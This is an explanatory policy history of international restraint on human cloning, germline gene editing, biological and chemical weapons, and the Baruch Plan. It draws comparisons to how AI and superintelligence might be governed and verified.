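Surprisingly, the United States has no national ban on human cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes a series of failed bills in Congress. In 2001 Representative James Greenwood proposed a ten-year ban on cloning to produce children. His bill would have let registered researchers clone embryos, but it never reached a vote. Senator Orrin Hatch repeatedly introduced bills that made a similar distinction, and they also failed. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender objected that such a law, which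 lets scientists make cloned embryos but forbids anyone to implant them, would create "a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". The House of Representatives passed a total ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate approved neither. Congress, like the UN, was deadlocked over whether to ban all human cloning or only cloning to produce children.

Even without a specific federal ban, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, was able to stop the work at a West Virginia laboratory run by Clonaid, the Raëlians' cloning organisation. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl, and by 2004 it was claiming 14 cloned children, but it never allowed independent tests and few people believed it.

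Langlois notes that most existing cloning bans refer to somatic cell nuclear transfer and so do not cover newer techniques. Scientists can now grow clusters of stem cells that behave for several days much like an embryo implanting in the womb. McKay (2026) writes in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no American law determines when such a cluster should count as an embryo. A limit on AI training compute would have a similar weakness, because developers might reach the same capability with less compute.

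Countries also continue to set their own rules on creating embryos for research, the issue that divided the UN two decades earlier. *Human embryos can now be created for experiments* (Mark, 2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to allow it. The lower house had approved the bill by 90 to 59 in December 2025.

### Tegmark's argument

Max Tegmark uses cloning to answer the claim that someone is bound to build superintelligence because it would bring so much money and power. In an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* in October 2025, he asked the presenter to imagine how much a person could earn by making a million copies of him with improved DNA. But he argued that scientists and the public had found the idea "disgusting" and had feared losing control over the human species. Cloning acquired a stigma, and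 bans followed. Tegmark said that "we've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" and can do so again.

Tegmark dated this discussion to the 1970s. Scientists and writers did debate cloning then, but the main rush to legislate came after Dolly. The later date helps his case, because many governments still banned reproductive cloning well before anybody could do it. Mitalipov's group was the first to clone a human embryo and obtain stem cells from it, in 2013. Governments acted without waiting for a disaster, and Tegmark wants them to show the same foresight about superintelligence.

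*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that governments might one day outlaw AI development out of a broad fear of it, like the fear people now have of cloning and of editing the genes of future children.

Human cloning is a sufficient example if Tegmark only needs a technology that people could have pursued and did not. But it shows that people can turn down something very profitable only if cloning really offered large profits and people's refusal is the reason there are no human clones.

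### Why there are no known human clones

For much of the period, the simplest explanation is that nobody could clone a person. When the Raëlians and others made their announcements, experienced laboratories could not keep a cloned human embryo alive for a week. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have done so in 2004, but his results were fraudulent. The restraint has therefore faced a serious test only since 2013, or perhaps since the monkey births of 2018.

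The law explains part of what has happened since then. A doctor who attempts human cloning in a country with a ban risks going to prison and losing their career, and most people with the necessary skills work in countries with some relevant regulation. But anyone determined enough could go where cloning is legal, as Clonaid tried to do. Greely, a law professor, doubts that legal changes explain why little has been heard about human cloning in recent years, since the laws had hardly changed in two decades while the technique had improved.

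Professional norms reach further, because scientists carry them across borders. In 2001 Ian Wilmut, who led the team that made Dolly, publicly opposed the plans of Antinori and Zavos. In *Don't Clone Humans!*, Jaenisch and Wilmut (2001) wrote that they would never favour copying a person, for social and ethical reasons, but that their immediate concern was how often cloning had failed in animals. Mitalipov had the skill to try to start a pregnancy with his embryos, but he did not try. Polls cited in The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* consistently show that the public also overwhelmingly opposes cloning children.

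These norms are hard to separate from the danger to the child, which would give even doctors with no objection to cloning itself good reason to refuse. The cloning researcher Robert Lanza told Scientific American that about 25% of cloned animals have overt problems, and compared human cloning to launching a baby in a rocket with an even chance of exploding. Some clones die just after birth and others die early. At the success rate of the 2018 monkey experiment, cloning a human would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies for each live birth.

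The same figures weaken Tegmark's suggestion that human cloning would be easily profitable. At that rate, a million copies of the presenter would require about 40 million cloned embryos and three million pregnancies. Success rates might improve with practice, but the clones would still be born as babies. A customer who wanted adult copies would have to wait some 20 years, and by then the clones would have lives and wishes of their own.

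The usual reply to Tegmark is that few people wanted clones in the first place. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist in London, says that nobody has suggested a good reason for cloning a person. According to Weintraub's *Cloning's Long Legacy*, he believes a clone could not replace a dead child or spouse, because upbringing and environment, as well as genes, shape people, and that the attempt would only deepen the family's grief. Demand from researchers also fell. In the mid-2000s the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without eggs or embryos. Dieter Egli of Columbia University says there is now very little funding for cloning research, and even less for work with human cells.

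Greely is not sure that demand for human cloning has disappeared. There are still grieving parents, ambitious young scientists and billionaires who might like a copy of themselves, and he calls their inaction a real mystery. But the animal trade suggests that there may be few such people. Companies legally clone pets and livestock, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years, yet Greely describes these markets as modest. If few owners pay to clone a dog, which is legal and raises much weaker moral objections, there may never have been much money in cloning people.

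No one can say exactly how much each cause contributed, since they have all operated together. The danger of cloning people is probably the most important, because it strengthened the laws and norms and put off customers. No one can tell whether moral objections alone would be enough to prevent cloning unless it becomes about as safe as ordinary fertility treatment. The weak demand for cloning matters most for the comparison with AI, because companies already earn billions from AI and expect to earn more from its successors. Cloning shows that people can give up a technology few of them badly want, which is considerably easier than what Tegmark asks.

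### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Scientists objected to altering the genes of future children for reasons similar to their objections to cloning, but gene editing was easier to use and its possible benefits were more attractive. CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, has been available since 2012. Greely says that a parent who could have an improved child would be unlikely to choose a copy of someone else.

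In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from human embryos he had edited with CRISPR. A third child was born some months later. The scientists Weintraub interviewed were horrified. At the end of 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The charge was illegal medical practice, because China had no specific crime of making edited babies. In 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a criminal offence in serious cases.

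Other governments have taken longer. In July 2026, nearly eight years after He Jiankui's announcement, Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

The norm against editing babies did not prevent the experiment, and the public learned of it only after the twins' birth. An optimist can still point out that almost every scientist able to edit a baby chose not to, and that the one who did went to prison. Greely thinks the sentence may have discouraged imitators, though he adds that it may only have made them more careful about where they work.

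How much this matters depends on how much damage one violation can do. He Jiankui put three children at risk, and governments still had time to punish him and tighten their laws. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, one developer who ignored a ban could endanger everyone, and a prison sentence would come too late.

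## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspectors

Hardly anyone wanted cloned babies, but both superpowers had built biological weapons by the 1960s. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had 187 parties in 2024, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale until the Soviet state collapsed. Diplomats have tried to add inspectors to the BWC, as a later treaty did for chemical weapons, but the United States ended the most serious attempt in 2001, and the present talks could still fail.

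### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In the late 1960s, the American biological arsenal had two types of agent for killing people, three for incapacitating them and two types of weapon for destroying crops (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*).

The pressure to rethink this arsenal came largely from controversy over chemicals. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew protests at home and abroad. Members of Congress began asking what else the Army was working on. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of both chemical and biological weapons, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons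 Convention*.

Nixon's *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) presented the outcome on 25 November that year. The United States would give up all biological weapons, including the incapacitating kinds, and do only defensive research, for example on vaccines. He told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks, and three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In the longer *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon said the review was the first of its kind in over 15 years and called the consequences of biological weapons "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable".

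His advisers had practical reasons as well. Commanders could not rely on germs in battle, because germs take days to make soldiers ill and can be killed by sunlight or blown back at the attacker. The United States also did not need them as a deterrent. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. If the United States stopped, it would lose little and might discourage others from starting.

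Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving out chemical weapons, which many armed forces still considered useful. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger recorded Nixon's decision to support the British draft, and in 1971 the Soviet government accepted a separate treaty. The two superpowers then settled most of the wording between them. They dropped a British plan for the UN secretary-general to investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons. American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and they had less reason to insist on verification because the United States was giving up its biological weapons anyway.

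### What the convention bans

Article I defines the ban by purpose. Members may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. A laboratory may therefore keep a few vials of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a factory that dries tonnes of anthrax spores for bombs breaks the treaty.

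The drafters could have listed forbidden organisms instead, but scientists would soon have found or made others. The 1971 wording covers even the viruses that researchers have recently designed with AI, if anyone makes them for hostile purposes. But under this wording, finding a dangerous germ does not prove a violation. Anyone checking compliance also has to judge how much of it a laboratory needs and what the staff intend to do with it.

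The main duties and procedures in the other articles are these:

- **Article II.** Members must destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use within nine months.
- **Article III.** They may not pass such weapons to anyone or help anyone make them.
- **Article IV.** Each government must enforce the ban on its own territory.
- **Article V.** Members promise to consult one another about any problem.
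- **Article VI.** A member that suspects a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
- **Article X.** Members have the right to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons in war, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited it.

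The complaints procedure is weak because any of the Security Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. No government used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running illegal biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

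### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In 1973, a year after signing the BWC, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons work. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000. Biopreparat produced huge quantities of germs, including anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some for delivery by intercontinental missiles.

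Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed a word of Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme. The United States had in fact destroyed its stocks, but the convention gave it no way to prove this to a suspicious rival.

The programme nearly came to light in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation and was again told that the cause was contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated this account in Washington in 1988, and Meselson, who had become a leading investigator of alleged biological weapons use, found it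 plausible.

The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria, whereas bad meat would mainly have infected the gut.

Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where the bacteria had come from. The researchers identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and interviewed survivors and relatives to learn where each patient had been during the day that April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Beyond it, sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people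 fell ill. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that a cloud of spores had escaped from the laboratory that day, and estimated that it might have weighed less than a gram.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet programme. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and gave evasive answers, but the visitors saw large production equipment and chambers for testing germ clouds. They left convinced that the programme was offensive. In December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites. He found no weapons programme and defected to the United States in 1992.

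That May, President Boris Yeltsin told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, he also admitted that the Soviet Union had continued its offensive programme throughout the Cold War. In September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits to biological sites. Some visits took place, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

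### What the treaty's machinery detected

None of the convention's procedures uncovered Biopreparat. The American questions in 1980 followed the spirit of Article V, but the Soviet Union answered them falsely. Nobody took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. In 1987 members began exchanging annual reports, called confidence-building measures, on their high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union left its weapons work out of its reports.

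Wasil and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of verification and the reliance on self-reporting. The Soviet case supports this view, although the 1991 visits suggest that inspectors would have had a difficult job, because hosts could hide a great deal even when visitors knew from a defector what to look for. But the programme was too big to hide completely, and the visits at least confirmed what Pasechnik had said.

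Reporting remains poor. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 113 members submitted reports in 2025 and 74 of them kept theirs private. The public could therefore read reports from only 39 countries, about one member in five.

The convention has a better record when judged by how many countries built such weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the negotiations for two decades, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and that the BWC deserves much of the credit. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA in August 2026, instead points to the weapons themselves, which he says are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to use and capable of infecting the attacker. These drawbacks were among the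 reasons Nixon gave the weapons up. Both explanations are probably partly right, since a treaty is easier to keep when most members do not want what it prohibits. The BWC did not stop the Soviet Union, which did want biological weapons.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

In 1991 members set up a group of experts, VEREX, to study how the ban might be verified. Yeltsin's admission the following year made the work more urgent. From 1995 diplomats negotiated a protocol, an additional treaty that members would have to ratify, and by spring 2001 they had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

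The draft would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and certain other sites. A new international organisation would have visited some of these at random to check that the declarations were accurate. It could also have investigated alleged violations on site.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Fermenters and freeze-dryers are common in industry, so most places with the equipment to make a biological weapon would not have appeared on the list. He also objected that inspectors could learn American companies' trade secrets and details of American defence research.

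These objections conflict, because closing the gap Mahley described would have required governments to declare more sites and let inspectors see more of them, which would have exposed more secrets. The United States was in effect saying that no acceptable amount of inspection would be enough. Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every cheat, because it would make cheating harder and give governments a regular way to get inside a suspicious laboratory.

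Biopreparat supports part of each side's case. Several of its institutes had laboratories of the kinds the draft covered, so a Soviet government bound by the protocol would have had to declare them or risk someone exposing the omission. Random visits might then have raised suspicions years before Pasechnik defected. But such visits would probably have missed a small programme in an ordinary factory, and by 2001 American officials were more worried about small programmes.

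The American government also had awkward secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors would have found it hard to confirm this, because a ban based on purpose depends so much on the owner's intentions.

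Governments never adopted the protocol. Several besides the United States had doubts about the draft, but none of them had been willing to take the blame for ending the talks. In December 2001 the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the members had to suspend their five-yearly review conference for a year.

### The working group and Trump's AI proposal

Members did not formally return to verification until their 2022 review conference. The conference created a working group to propose ways to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It must report to the next review conference, in 2027.

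In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead a global effort to enforce the BWC, and promised an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a meaningful opportunity for advocates of a stronger convention, since the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades.

The American government has added little since. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders reports that the government published no plan and submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks. It instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification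 in his closing paragraph but did not connect it with AI. Zanders also heard a rumour in Geneva that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had pushed for the passage late in the drafting of Trump's speech, which would explain the lack of preparation.

According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, AI could still help by translating and comparing the annual reports, then checking them against budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. If a laboratory that usually publishes a lot suddenly stopped publishing, or began buying equipment for handling highly infectious germs, the software could alert a human analyst, and a government could ask questions under Article V.

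Such a system would have the most data on the countries that publish most, so it might repeatedly flag open societies and overlook secretive ones. Members would also have to agree on who runs it, and they are unlikely to accept findings from software they cannot examine. Most importantly, an alert is only a reason to look more closely, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Without inspectors, members could only have questioned a government like the Soviet one again, and it would have lied again.

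The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025. Russia then blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day. When the group met again in August 2026, Russia and Iran objected most to the draft's general direction, but the United States also questioned the wording on "legally-binding" verification measures. Members disagreed about export controls too. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon.

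By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports good progress on the verification section but adds that only five working days remained. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* (2026) dates the final session 7 to 11 December 2026.

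Even complete success would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft that Zanders describes would set up another working group, open to all members, to develop verification measures that might or might not be legally binding. The members rejected a finished protocol twenty-five years ago and are now discussing whether to start negotiating a new one.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

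The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, also defines its ban by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it in war. The CWC adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments report and where inspectors look.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or defence. Schedule 2 consists mostly of weapon ingredients that also have modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. Members can amend the schedules,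 and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury the year before.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to declared plants to compare the equipment and records with what the government has reported. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site at short notice, and the accused country can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote, so even a powerful country can't block one alone. The inspected country may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation.

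In the CWC's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's strongest power. Governments may have feared raising a false alarm, provoking retaliation or exposing their intelligence sources.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose |
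| Lists | None | Three schedules that guide reporting and inspection |
| Reports from members | Annual, but many members send none | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared military and industrial sites |
| After an accusation | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection, which the host can't refuse |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of three people when members created it in 2006 | A large secretariat with its own inspectors |

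The inspectors' clearest success was the destruction of declared stockpiles. Governments declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them while OPCW staff watched. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, more than a decade after the treaty's final deadline. Cost, technical problems and local worries about pollution caused most of the delays. Because inspectors could see the remaining stocks, other members had little reason to treat the delays as cheating.

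Syria is the most serious failure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But Bashar al-Assad's government had kept some of its capability. Its forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in April 2017 and repeatedly dropped chlorine on rebel areas. Chlorine is not on any of the convention's schedules because it is so common in industry, but the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

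This time international bodies detected the violation. OPCW investigators collected samples and interviewed witnesses, and a joint team with the UN blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia used its Security Council veto to end that team's work in 2017. The OPCW's members then voted to let the organisation itself name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. None of this forced Assad to give up what he had hidden. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, a new Syrian government invited the inspectors to look for what was left.

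The OPCW found Syria's cheating within a few years and documented it publicly, while outsiders needed more than a decade and two defectors to understand the Soviet program, Biopreparat. The comparison slightly favors the OPCW, since Syria was using its weapons on people and the Soviet Union was only preparing to. In both cases, a permanent member of the Security Council was an obstacle to punishment.

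### Why chemistry got inspectors and biology did not

Biological weapons are harder to detect through inspections than chemical weapons, partly for physical reasons. An army that wants to fight with nerve gas needs many tonnes of it, along with factories, specific ingredients and storage depots, all of which inspectors can count. A biological programme may not need a stockpile, because it can keep a small sample of a germ and grow a large supply in days or weeks. Its equipment also looks ordinary. Lewis recalls that early proposals for biological controls even considered restrictions on breweries. A laboratory can also clean its equipment quickly, before inspectors arrive.

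The chemical and drug industries also took different sides on inspections. Chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design inspections they could accept, because they disliked the association with poison gas and feared export restrictions if the talks failed. American drug companies opposed random visits under the biological protocol. A stolen strain of bacteria or a glimpse of a production method could be very valuable to a competitor, and the companies saw little benefit in return.

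Timing also helped the chemical weapons negotiations. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and finds that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think such agreements need rivals who feel vulnerable but have begun to trust each other, as the superpowers did at the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union accepted the idea of compulsory challenge inspections for chemical weapons in 1987, and the CWC was ready by 1992. The biological protocol was ready only in 2001, when a new American administration was turning away from several arms control agreements.

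Timing can't be the whole explanation. American companies and officials accepted the CWC's inspectors when the United States ratified it in 1997, but they were resisting intrusive visits in the talks on the biological protocol, which had begun two years earlier. Since the political climate was the same, this suggests that the differences between the technologies and between the industries also mattered.

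The United States and the Soviet Union also had less to bargain over than they did with chemical weapons. Both had large chemical stockpiles, and each wanted to watch the other destroy its weapons. But Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return. His decision made a quick treaty possible, but it left the Soviet Union with no American stockpile to trade its own against and gave American negotiators little reason to hold out for inspectors.

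## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried twice to control nuclear technology worldwide. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb, but the talks failed within months. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is less ambitious. Its members run their own reactors and fuel plants, but only five of them may have nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check the others. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, though scholars disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this.

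### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

After American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people's first idea was to outlaw the weapon and send inspectors to enforce the ban. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out a policy. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, guided it on the science. The other three were company executives.

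Seven weeks later, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so inspectors would have to watch all of it. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Few able people would want the job, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not search for factories that used principles unknown to them. Most seriously, countries with their own plants would suspect one another of secret weapons work, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start some.

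The consultants proposed that a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the uranium mines, run all the dangerous plants and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. An enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. Any inspectors under the Biological Weapons Convention would have to judge intent, because that ban depends on purpose.

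The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments would also have plants within reach. The consultants wanted the United States and every other member to be reasonably secure even if the scheme collapsed.

The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled the uranium would control the bomb. The consultants also wrongly thought the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it useless for weapons.

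### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present American policy to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and he rewrote it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, lists ego among his reasons.

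Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was penalties for violations. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch called for swift and certain penalties for anyone who possessed a bomb or the material for one, seized an Authority plant, obstructed its staff or ran a dangerous project without a licence. He also proposed that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

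Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Council's permission, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch left himself little room to compromise by telling the public so often how much the veto mattered.

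### Who would give up what first

The order of concessions was a more serious problem. The United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Even if a plan would eventually leave them equal, one of them might be dangerously exposed while it was being carried out.

Baruch's plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole control system was working. So the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets first, and the Americans could then abandon the plan and keep what they had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint in 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its uranium deposits and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was "asking her to reveal her only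 two cards immediately".

A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories could also have served as a list of targets. In the late 1940s, several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war.

The Americans also had fears. Acheson's committee estimated that the first technical disclosures might cut as much as a year from the five years a capable country would need to build a bomb. American troops were also going home, and officials saw the bomb as their main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

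Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, countries would also have six months to pass laws punishing violations. They would discuss how to check compliance only afterwards. The United States would thus have destroyed its bombs with no way to know whether the Soviet Union was building any.

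| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or runs them | The same | Each country keeps its own |
| Uranium mines | The authority owns them | Companies can operate them under the authority's supervision | Each country keeps its own |
| Penalties | Left open | Severe, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
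| American bombs | The authority takes them over in the last stage | The United States disposes of them once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |

In July Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could never guarantee peace. By the autumn Soviet diplomats saw that this position looked bad. The historian David Holloway describes their cables to Stalin in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported on 7 November that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Two days later Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway cautions that this attention to wording does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible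 or even wanted one.

Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked Baruch's inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported his demand for an immediate showdown. On 30 December 1946 the commission nevertheless approved a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan was effectively dead.

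### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In October 1946 another Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference.

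The American government was hardly more committed. By mid-1946 it had lost hope of an agreement and was continuing the talks mainly for propaganda. Many officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and later compared the two countries' industries to an oxcart and an automobile. In 1945 he had supported the publication of an official primer on the bomb, thinking it would be of little use to Soviet scientists. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, took most American planners by surprise. A country that overestimates its lead will demand too much in return for giving it up, and the leading country in AI could make the same mistake.

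The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe underlay all this. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

They doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. In their view, success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, rough parity in nuclear and conventional arms, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. They also warn against concluding much from the outcome of a single case, especially when historians know less about the Soviet side.

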